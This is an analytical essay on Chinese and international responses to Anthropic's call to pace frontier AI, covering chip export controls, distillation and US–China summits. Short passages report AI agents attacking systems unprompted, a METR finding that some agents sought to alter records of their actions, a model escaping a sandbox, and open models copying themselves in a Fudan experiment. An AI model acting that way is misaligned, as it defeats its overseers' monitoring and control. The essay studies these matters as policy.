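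Other outlets presented the incident as a national success. State-run channels on the microblogging site Weibo promoted hashtags saying that OpenAI had lost control of its model and that Hugging Face had sought help from a Chinese one. Xinhua wrote that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had "saved the day". Yacine Jernite, head of machine learning at Hugging Face, told CNBC that the company had used the model to analyse the attack and contain it very quickly. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both OpenAI's report and the independent one, found no evidence that open models provided significant defence during the attack. GLM-5.2 mostly helped to reconstruct it afterwards. ChinaTalk doubts that Beijing ordered the patriotic coverage, because nationalist content attracts an audience in China anyway.

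Chinese security specialists were more thoughtful. Zhou Hongyi, a founder of the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, was struck that a human hacker may give up after several hundred failures, but an agent "only needs to never get tired". He wanted hard limits on agents' running time, computing power, permissions and network access, and a circuit breaker to stop them as soon as something looks wrong. Huang Wenhong, of a research institute under China's industry ministry, advised companies to treat every agent as a potential insider threat and to use AI to monitor AI systems.

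Zhou Hongyi and Huang describe the incident as a containment problem that engineers can solve with better isolation and monitoring. Amodei also sees a problem of motivation, because nobody had told the agents to attack. According to METR, at least one in five agents showed an interest in altering the records of what they had done. Monitoring that relies on those records is less reliable if the agents want to falsify them. The two views are compatible, and Redwood Research itself specialises in containing models that might be working against their developers. But someone who thinks mainly about containment can expect to fix the problem without slowing AI development.

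Chinese AI developers seemed less concerned in late September. According to Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, they dismissed the American alarm as hypocrisy and regarded loss of control as a purely American problem. This is a strange conclusion, since the Chinese model Kimi K3 had got around a British sandbox in August. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) took up this risk on 1 October in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

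### The Chinese scientists who fear catastrophe

At least three Chinese scientists signed the American Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They were Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu president who leads an AI institute at Tsinghua, his Tsinghua colleague Zhan Xianyuan, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. That July, Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction because people had not found a way to protect themselves from machines that exploit human weaknesses.

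In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour). One red line was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Chinese scientists had warned about recursive self-improvement two and a half years before Amodei made it his main reason for slowing down. The group, again including Yao, met in Shanghai in July 2025 and called for red lines that countries could verify.

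Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin went further in October 2025, when they signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. They are two of China's best-known computer scientists, and their support for a stricter policy than Amodei has ever asked for is hard to reconcile with the view that fear of AI is an American invention.

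Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI, who also signed the Beijing red lines, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory are among the most vocal Chinese scientists on safety, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* Both lead state-backed laboratories. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2024, Zhou argued that safety lagged far behind capability and that the two should advance together, along a 45-degree line. This is in effect an argument for pacing, since a developer whose safety work has fallen behind would have to let it catch up. A year later, his laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework with "red lines" that models must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings.

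Zeng Yi heads an AI safety institute in Beijing that opened in 2024. In February 2025, several leading universities and laboratories launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the launch as a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China, but expects substantial difficulties at home. The association connects existing institutions and has no power over companies, so it can more easily represent Chinese scientists abroad than delay a Chinese model.

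Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, drawing on a database kept by Concordia AI, reports that Chinese AI safety papers increased from a couple a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by the middle of 2026. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, estimates the output of the United States and other English-speaking countries at between 50 and a few hundred. Much of the Chinese work closely resembles Western work. In December 2024, for example, researchers at Fudan University gave two open-weight models tools and told them to copy themselves. Alibaba's Qwen model succeeded in 90% of trials and Meta's Llama in 50%. Success on a cooperative researcher's computer doesn't show that the models could escape onto the internet, but the experiment tested a scenario that the Chinese government's first safety framework had described only three months earlier.

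We can't tell from this how many Chinese scientists share the fear. Gao Wen, who advises the state on AI, clearly doesn't see it as a reason to hold back research. Officials' views are somewhere in between. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment's *How China Views AI Risks and What to Do About Them* found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models in the second version of China's framework. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom ChinaTalk cites, argues that China won't do much until it regards AI safety as a domestic priority, and compares this to its climate policy a decade ago.

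### What the opinion polls measure

Ordinary Chinese people are far more enthusiastic about AI than Americans. In spring 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. The public relations firm Edelman polled about 5,000 people in five countries in October 2025 and found that 87% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, against 32% of Americans. More than half of the Chinese respondents welcomed the growing use of AI, but only 17% of the Americans did.

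The Ipsos question is about products, so somebody who likes a translation app and a self-driving taxi can agree with the statement and still think that a future system might kill everyone. Neither survey included questions about extinction, loss of control or slowing AI development, so the results don't show that the Chinese public rejects Amodei's warning. Ipsos also cautions that its online respondents in China are more urban, educated and prosperous than the general population. Such people probably gain more from AI than farmers or factory workers do.

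Censorship also makes Chinese survey answers harder to interpret. AI is a national priority that Xi promotes, so respondents may prefer not to criticise it to a stranger. Years of positive coverage may also have made people's sincere opinions more favourable. But censorship can't account for the whole difference. Ipsos found almost as much enthusiasm in Indonesia (80%) and Thailand (77%), and neither country controls news about AI as China does. People in countries that have grown richer with new technology may expect more good from AI.

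### Later, less important, or from the wrong people?

The two countries may differ because they have different beliefs about timing. If very powerful AI is decades away, a slowdown now makes little sense. This would explain the calm in Chinese ministries, whose published targets for AI run to 2035 and concern how widely people use it. But it doesn't fit what Chinese developers have said. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that artificial general intelligence might take two, five or ten years. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that it was certain to come and that his company's final goal was superintelligence. Liu expects his own craft to last a year at most.

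In a 2016 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 28 years among those who took their first degree in China and 76 years among those who took it in the United States. A decade of progress has made both figures obsolete, but at that time the Chinese-educated researchers expected powerful AI much sooner, even though they were not the most worried about it.

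Someone may also expect powerful AI soon and trust the government to handle it. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), republished from The New York Times, Lily Kuo writes that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. The Chinese state could certainly do this to a laboratory in Hangzhou. These measures would help much less against the botnet that Amodei describes, which would run on hijacked computers in many countries, and cutting China off from the internet would itself do enormous damage.

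Priorities explain more of the difference than timing does. Thorbecke wrote in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 15 September 2026) that people using AI to tear society apart is a more immediate nightmare for Beijing than rogue agents. China's binding rules, which emphasize content and public opinion, support this. Among engineers, including Liu, the more immediate fear is about work and wealth. Another DeepSeek researcher, Chen Deli, told a conference in November 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, because it might take over most people's jobs within ten or twenty years.

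Distrust explains the comparison of Anthropic to Hitler better than a difference in priorities does, since many Americans also worry more about jobs than about extinction. The Global Times's coverage comes close to testing this explanation. On 10 September, the newspaper told Chinese readers that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humanity within this decade. It relayed the warning from Axios as news, under a headline that Cowhig (2026), in a post on his translation blog, gives as a "Doomsday Warning". Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive gave a milder version of the warning and added measures against China. Although neither the danger nor the company had changed, the newspaper called this version a script from the Cold War.

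The test is imperfect because the Global Times could report a warning without believing it, and a story about American AI running out of control suits the newspaper anyway. Still, it continued to treat the danger as real after the essay. Late on 14 September, Chen (2026) argued in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that crowning a winner clearly would not make the shared risks of AI disappear.

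Distrust has also spread into technical safety work. On the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao Qian describes how China's national vulnerability database classed a flaw in Claude as a planted backdoor, after which Alibaba banned the model internally. Washington, meanwhile, was considering extra security reviews for Chinese models. Xiao also told the Global Times that Anthropic's proposals would protect its competitive advantage. Nine days before the essay, though, Xiao (2026) had argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical cooperation on the risks of frontier AI. She evidently believes in the danger and doubts Anthropic, two views that are compatible.

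Beijing may also find distrust convenient. If it does not want to slow its companies down, it can dismiss the call by attacking an American messenger, but it would need another excuse if Andrew Yao brought the same message. Xiao suggests that the two governments organise their discussions around the categories in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and whose first advisory panel included Zeng Yi. If Chinese officials took the danger of losing control of AI more seriously when it was presented this way, Amodei's authorship would have been much of the problem. If they still had no interest in slowing down, their beliefs about the danger and the priority they give it would need to be re-examined.

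## Would a slowdown hold China back or help it? Commentary from Europe and Asia

Chinese newspapers assumed that Amodei's plan would hold China back if carried out. On 16 September, Qi quoted experts who saw the whole American debate as an effort to contain China. The same day, Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, on the British opinion site UnHerd, that the plan would help China instead. Leavy agrees with President Trump that whoever wins AI wins, and thinks Amodei's plan is the wrong way to win it.

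Leavy thinks a country can win either by producing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that the plan would hurt America's chances of both. As Leavy reads the plan, Amodei wants someone to be in charge of every new model, with inspectors inside the laboratory, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up that control. Leavy writes that China already leads in open-weight models and that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. He expects China to gain great leverage over developing countries that build on its models.

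He is right that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, but Amodei's limits are for frontier companies. The best Chinese open models are some months behind the frontier, so an American company could publish an equally good one without coming near those limits, and could let evaluators examine it first. The plan would mainly affect the release of the strongest models, which American companies mostly keep closed already. Open models also give China less leverage than it might seem, because a ministry in Nairobi that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it whatever Beijing wants. China's influence would come from later versions and from engineers who have got used to Chinese tools.

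A more basic disagreement concerns Leavy's other route to victory, which is to build superintelligence first. If the first country to build it wins, a slowdown makes America less likely to win, and the phrase in UnHerd's picture caption, "painful self-sabotage", is a fair description. But Amodei doubts that anyone yet knows how to control such a system, and if he is right, the first country to build one may lose control of it.

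### Other views from Europe and Asia

In January Amodei would have agreed with Leavy, as Puel noted in the Paris journal Le Grand Continent. Puel also judged Anthropic's one unilateral commitment, letting evaluators in, to be modest. This bears on Leavy's argument because the commitment gives China nothing. Any benefit to China would have to come from the limits on progress, which the companies had not yet agreed on.

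*China bogeyman looms large over American firms' AI doomsday scenario* (The Guardian, 2026) examines why American AI companies talk about China so much. According to a Chinese summary by Guancha, the newspaper attributed this to economic self-interest and to a hawkish view of foreign policy that has deep roots in the technology world and has made allies of AI safety advocates and neoconservatives. Anthropic has spent millions of dollars lobbying for stronger regulation, while promising to oppose any policy that it thinks would let China overtake America. The Guardian also found differences within the industry, describing Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as seeing the competition more in business terms and noting that Hassabis rarely talks about China in public. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supports the use of Chinese models.

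Mok, the Hong Kong technologist, thinks the talk of slowing down is as much about competition with China and the deadlock in Washington as about safety. His suspicion is more useful than the Global Times' because under it the executives could be both frightened and self-interested, but it doesn't settle which country would gain from a slowdown.

A reader's letter in The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language newspaper, came closer to that question. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser thought it unrealistic to call China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. The letter cites a study in which describing adversaries negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats. The writer admits that the study was about the public, not leaders. Xi Jinping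 is unlikely to refuse a useful agreement because an American executive was rude. But an American president who wanted one would have to defend it to voters who had heard for years that China could not be trusted.

The writer also asks how other Western democracies would respond. Their response matters because America can't enforce the chip controls alone. *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, an article on the technology site The Decoder, reports that Anthropic credits the democracies' lead in computing power to export controls and to innovation at companies including Taiwan's TSMC and the Dutch company ASML. The Dutch government might be slower to stop ASML's sales to China if it thought the plan mostly served American companies.

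### A hypothetical lead of six months

Leavy and the Global Times can't both be right about the result, but an example with invented numbers shows how either could be. Suppose that America leads China by six months, measured in months of progress at today's pace, and that American companies then work at half speed for a year. They make six months of progress instead of twelve. Their lead at the end depends on how much progress China makes that year.

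| Hypothetical case | American pace | Chinese pace | American lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Full | Full | 6 months |
| America slows down, China does not | Half | Full | 0 months |
| Both slow down equally | Half | Half | 6 months |
| America slows down, China slows down more | Half | A third | 8 months |
| Only China slows down | Full | A third | 14 months |

If China keeps its pace, it adds twelve months of progress and draws level, which is the gift Leavy described. If tighter controls cut its pace to a third, it adds only four months, and America's lead grows to eight months even though American companies have slowed down, which is the containment the Global Times described. The slowdown shortens America's lead by six months in either case, since without it the lead would have been six months instead of zero, or fourteen instead of eight. Leavy is therefore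 right that the slowdown helps China, and the Global Times is right that the controls hold it back. They disagree about the whole plan because they assume different things about how much the controls would slow China.

Amodei wants "an extra year or two", and American companies would have to work at half speed for two years to gain one. The controls would have to cut China's pace by more than a quarter over those two years to preserve any American lead, and by more than half to widen it. China's present pace already reflects the existing controls, so these cuts would have to come from new measures or better enforcement.

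The last case in the table is the worst for China. Amodei did not propose it, but he can only slow down Anthropic. Washington sets chip policy, and it can adopt his controls while rejecting his slowdown. Stan pointed out in The Next Web, an Amsterdam technology site, that a chief executive's blog post is not White House policy. Garekar gives a reason to expect this combination. When the White House wanted to block two of Anthropic's models in June, it had to use export control law because America has no federal safety law for AI. The government was better equipped to restrict exports than to slow companies down at home, and in November it tightened its chip rules without asking anyone to slow down.

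Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society criticises much the same combination in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, which describes Washington's strategy as "maximum acceleration" together with "maximum denial" of chips and technology to Beijing. He accepts that the competition and the risks are real, but thinks the strategy could produce outcomes far worse than the threat it addresses. Amodei's plan answers half of this objection, because it would reduce the acceleration somewhat but keep the denial.

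Two months after the essay, America had not slowed to half speed, and Anthropic had not given China the gift that Leavy feared. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. In the British weekly The New World, d'Ancona's *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (2026) argued that the company's planned share sale and the technology's breakneck pace were bringing an AI catastrophe closer.

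### How much do chip controls slow China?

No one can observe how China would have developed with free access to Nvidia's chips since 2022, so any answer is an estimate. Nothing suggests that China would slow down by choice, so chip export controls would have to slow it. Lin reports that China's leading AI companies want to overtake America, whatever it takes.

Chinese AI trails American AI by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, but the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months. It hasn't grown steadily, as it should have if the controls were severely restricting Chinese AI. Nor has it disappeared, although China has plenty of good engineers and electricity. Chinese start-ups appeared to be gaining ground in the months before the essay, according to a CNBC report that Guancha relayed. Given this record, the controls may have held China back a good deal, or they may have made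 little difference because China would have followed closely behind anyway.

Chinese developers are more credible than Anthropic about China's weaknesses, because they have little to gain by admitting them. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it. A month later Lin Junyang, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%. He said that OpenAI could devote enormous computing power to research, while Chinese teams used most of theirs to serve customers. Money may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI had raised far more than DeepSeek, but Alibaba was also short of chips despite being rich.

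A shortage of chips is much harder to convert into months of lead. In spring 2025 Epoch AI estimated that America had about 75% of the capacity of the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15%. That fivefold advantage coincided with a lead of roughly seven months. The true advantage may have been smaller, since Chinese companies hide some of their machines and rent others abroad. Even so, the comparison suggests that a large change in chip supply could have a fairly modest effect on the lead.

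Anthropic is much more confident. In the worse of the two futures in its May paper, China is competitive near the frontier in 2028 because American policymakers either failed to build on their lead or loosened the controls. Anthropic sells models that compete with China's, so its forecast needs independent support. Its best argument is that closing the loopholes in the controls could slow China more than the record since 2022 suggests. If Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asia, the controls have never had their full effect.

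The measures would also take effect at different speeds. A ban on renting chips abroad could interrupt a Chinese company's training within weeks. A ban on selling new chips leaves the old ones running for years, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment affect factories that China has yet to build. Amodei expected America's lead to widen over three to five years, but a slowdown would reduce it from the first month. Leavy's prediction therefore seems more likely for the first year or so, unless the ban on renting chips works very well. The Global Times' reading becomes more plausible later, if Chinese chipmakers are still far behind by then.

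### What Chinese models owe to American ones

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is another reason to doubt that China's pace is entirely its own. DeepSeek published the clearest experiment on the technique's value in January 2025, using two Chinese models. Its researchers trained one copy of a medium-sized Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. They trained another copy on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1. On a hard American mathematics competition, the first copy solved 47% of the problems, the second nearly 73%, and R1 itself almost 80%.

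A company that can copy a stronger model saves a lot of computing power and may get a better result than it could alone. But DeepSeek's copy performed worse than R1, the model it learned from, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing limits would probably still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Chinese companies may gain less from American models than this experiment suggests, because DeepSeek could train on R1's full reasoning, while American companies usually hide or summarise their models' reasoning.

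How much Chinese companies rely on training their models on the output of American ones is disputed. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is accurate, the companies thought Claude's answers were worth considerable effort to collect, but that doesn't show how much the answers improved their models. DeepSeek had told the journal Nature in 2025 that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning, though it acknowledged that its base model was trained on web pages containing AI-generated text, as most models are. Anthropic and DeepSeek both have a stake in the dispute, and outsiders can't inspect the training data.

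The hypothetical treats the two countries' speeds as independent, but China's speed depends on America's if Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation. A company that learns from American models can advance at full speed while it is behind, but once it catches up it has nothing better to copy. A slower American frontier would then let China draw level but not pull far ahead, so after the first year Leavy's gift would be smaller than the table suggests. A successful crackdown on distillation would slow China sooner, but it would also push Chinese laboratories to learn to advance without American help, which is the skill Amodei should least want them to develop.

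### A lead in what?

These calculations treat a country's lead as a single number. Bauschard complained that Amodei never defines a lead, and he would object to the table for the same reason. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October without changing what either army could do. Bauschard wants to know whether an advantage is offensive or defensive, whether it works outside a benchmark, whether it survives the other side's countermeasures and how long it lasts. His example of an advantage that would count is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from.

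JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) similarly describes the AI contest as changing from a race for chips and better models into a test of each country's government and economy. A lead of that kind is hard to measure in months.

Amodei has a reasonable reply, at least about cyberattacks. He could define the lead as the time until a Chinese developer has a model that can do a specific dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. China's state security minister evidently thinks such gaps matter, since he named two American models as threats to China's critical infrastructure. Amodei could add that AI now helps build its successors, so a lead in models may turn into a lead in many other things. He has less to say about drones, his own example of military domination, because China makes most of the world's small drones.

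Bauschard's objection is also a problem for Amodei's rule that companies may slow down only by the amount of their lead. Suppose America were nine months ahead in mathematics but only two months ahead in cyberattacks. A six-month slowdown would be safe in mathematics but would risk letting China overtake America in cyberattacks. The rule would have to limit the slowdown to the smallest lead in any ability that could do serious military harm, and someone would have to measure the lead in each one.

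### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written for Tech Policy Press, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to the head of an AI company deciding how the industry slows down. His objection would stand even if Amodei were right about China. Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way.

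Karpf is most persuasive about the embedded evaluators' careers. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs. Matching the salary with money from Anthropic's own funders would solve that problem but create a worse one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them.

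Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei asks governments to make evaluators compulsory. A law could also require that evaluators be paid from public funds and bar them from joining companies they had assessed. Karpf would prefer the Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer protection and competition agency, to hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause, as its former chair Lina Khan has suggested. An advantage is that the agency already exists, but liability comes after the harm, which is too late for the kind of accident Amodei fears.

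David Sacks took almost the opposite view of liability. He had told the companies to slow down by themselves if they were worried, and he thought their "massive product-liability exposure" already gave them a selfish reason to do so. Altman had done something similar, according to the Axios report that Mok reproduces, when he told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale.

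A company that slows down alone may not gain much time. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) estimates that Anthropic will end up with a lead of less than a month to use for alignment research. America's lead over China is much longer, but no single company controls it, so companies could use it only by slowing down together. Someone would then have to tell them when it was running out. Anthropic should not be the one to do so, because a smaller estimate of America's lead would let it return to full speed sooner and make its case for tighter controls on China look stronger.

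## What Washington and Beijing did next

In the twelve weeks after Amodei's essay, neither the United States nor China told its AI companies to slow down. Presidents Trump and Xi met twice in that time, first in Washington and then in Shenzhen. China drafted export controls on its own AI technology, and the United States made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad.

### The incident channel promised in September

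Xi visited the White House on Thursday 24 September. He urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Headlines about China rejecting a slowdown had suggested that the two leaders' positions would be the other way around. But Xi had also talked about human control in July, and the phrase doesn't commit a government to slowing down, because one that trusts its safeguards can claim to control AI at any speed. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail.

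The most practical result was a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two leaders agreed to create it, and Amodei cites a White House fact sheet on the visit for the steps towards such a hotline. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

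Mills describes a weaker outcome, in which the two sides would continue the AI dialogue they had agreed on in Beijing in the spring and would only discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents. He quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, saying the meeting brought "no specific new AI developments". Mills writes for a minor site, but Greer's remark is hard to reconcile with a finished agreement. The safest reading is that the two sides have promised a channel but not yet settled the details.

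If an American company's AI agents broke into servers in Shanghai, Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the American government, and a quick call could stop them from retaliating. But officials can only report what they know about. China's reporting rules are based on damage, so officials in Beijing might never learn of a harmless near miss. In America, companies' reports under the new laws go to the states, not to Washington.

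### Guardrails without a text in Shenzhen

The two presidents met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They still agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but not how to define it. In its account of the talks, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in her December column *The AI arms race has a new front*.

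The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the most specific result to CNBC, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

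Bessent's wording is ambiguous. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that superintelligence should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that chose and killed a single soldier by itself would violate the first statement but perhaps not the second. This is a large gap, because drones were Amodei's example of how China might dominate democracies. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covered much less, but the White House included it in its written account of the meeting.

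The Shenzhen meeting also tested Ding's warning that tighter chip controls would undermine safety talks. The US Commerce Department had announced a new chip rule four days earlier, and it took effect on the day of the meeting. Xi still met Trump and discussed AI safety, which counts against the Global Times' assumption that a country can't contain a rival and still want to cooperate with it. But Xi had other reasons to attend. BigGo Finance reports that the talks also covered roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions and a trade truce due to expire in January. The meeting produced so little on AI that Ding could still be right, since nobody knows what the two sides would have put in writing without the rule.

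### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, meaning that exporters would need a licence. The prohibited technologies include the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data, and of agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work.

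The draft treats handing over a technology differently from letting foreigners use it. For example, a Chinese developer needs an export licence to install a model containing restricted technology on a Brazilian bank's own servers. The controls do not apply if the bank uses the same model over the internet through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Part of the draft took effect the day it came out, and companies must now register certain transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

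AsiaOne reports that the draft exempts technology that developers have already made public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. This lets Xi keep his promise to the BRICS countries. However, officials can still delay or refuse a simplified licence. If the final version requires one for new open-weight models that contain restricted technology, Beijing could hold back a release before anyone can copy it. Nothing suggests that the ministries wrote the draft for that purpose, though the commerce ministry did name preventing misuse as one aim.

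China and the United States justify their export controls in similar terms. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) says China wants to protect its core technologies while "remaining committed to high-level openness". The BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs American export controls, says it promotes "global adoption of American technology" while protecting sensitive technologies. In September, China's safety framework listed other countries' export controls as a hazard of AI. A month later, the Global Times called China's own controls a "necessary step" for national security.

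That is inconsistent, but the two policies are not equivalent. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the draft revision as routine and aimed at no particular country, whereas the American rule targets customers by where their companies are headquartered. The draft would also do little to slow American AI, because American companies do not depend on Chinese technology the way Chinese companies depend on Nvidia's chips.

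### The American rule on rented chips

The new rule restricts remote access, the renting of chips abroad, by regulating those who supply chips to the data centre. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and the rule applies wherever the data centre is.

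"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. One Nvidia H100 scores just under 16,000, so about 760 reach the threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with about the same score, and frontier companies now use far more. Operators must combine the totals of linked data centres that work as one. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected places, which would be enough to run a model for many customers but poorly suited to training a large one.

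Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is vague and works only on operators who want to buy more American chips, though most do. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments are contestable, so lawsuits may follow.

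Beyond remote access, the rule now requires exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying customers headquartered in the United States. But the bureau also repealed most of President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, including a separate export category for model weights. It had not been enforcing that rule.

Amodei asked in September for a crackdown on remote access to data centres outside China, and two months later he got one, at least on paper. The rule sets up a licensing system with a threshold rather than a ban, and it includes five countries his request had not named. His essay was probably not the cause. Anthropic had asked for the same thing in May, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* presented the rule as overdue just before it was announced. The BIS said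 that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Amodei had endorsed Treasury head Bessent's warning about a Chinese lead, so the two men already agreed. The essay may have added to the pressure, but Chinese critics who treat the rule as Amodei's plan being carried out overstate his influence.

Washington also gave Amodei some encouragement on the other half of the plan. He writes that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The chip rule is law, however, while advocating evaluators does not make them mandatory.

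### Moonshot's forecast and the bills in Congress

Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, expects the rule to affect it. If it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, the time between its major models would double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each model still improved on the last by about as much, Moonshot would progress at half its former pace.

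The forecast is one company's guess about the worst case. Operators may get licences, smugglers may fill some of the gap, and Moonshot could make each new model a bigger improvement on the last. A company that wants foreign governments to resist the rule might also exaggerate. Still, Moonshot's own people apparently think this rule could hold China back, which fits poorly with the Global Times' July claim that American barriers had failed to do so.

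Congress might go further. In early December lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill and sought Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three proposals that Amodei supports. As introduced, the MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China much as it reviews arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location.

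Location checks could also help verify a future agreement to slow down, but only on American chips. The other two bills would push Chinese developers towards Huawei chips, which is the difficulty Ding had raised.

### Amodei's second essay

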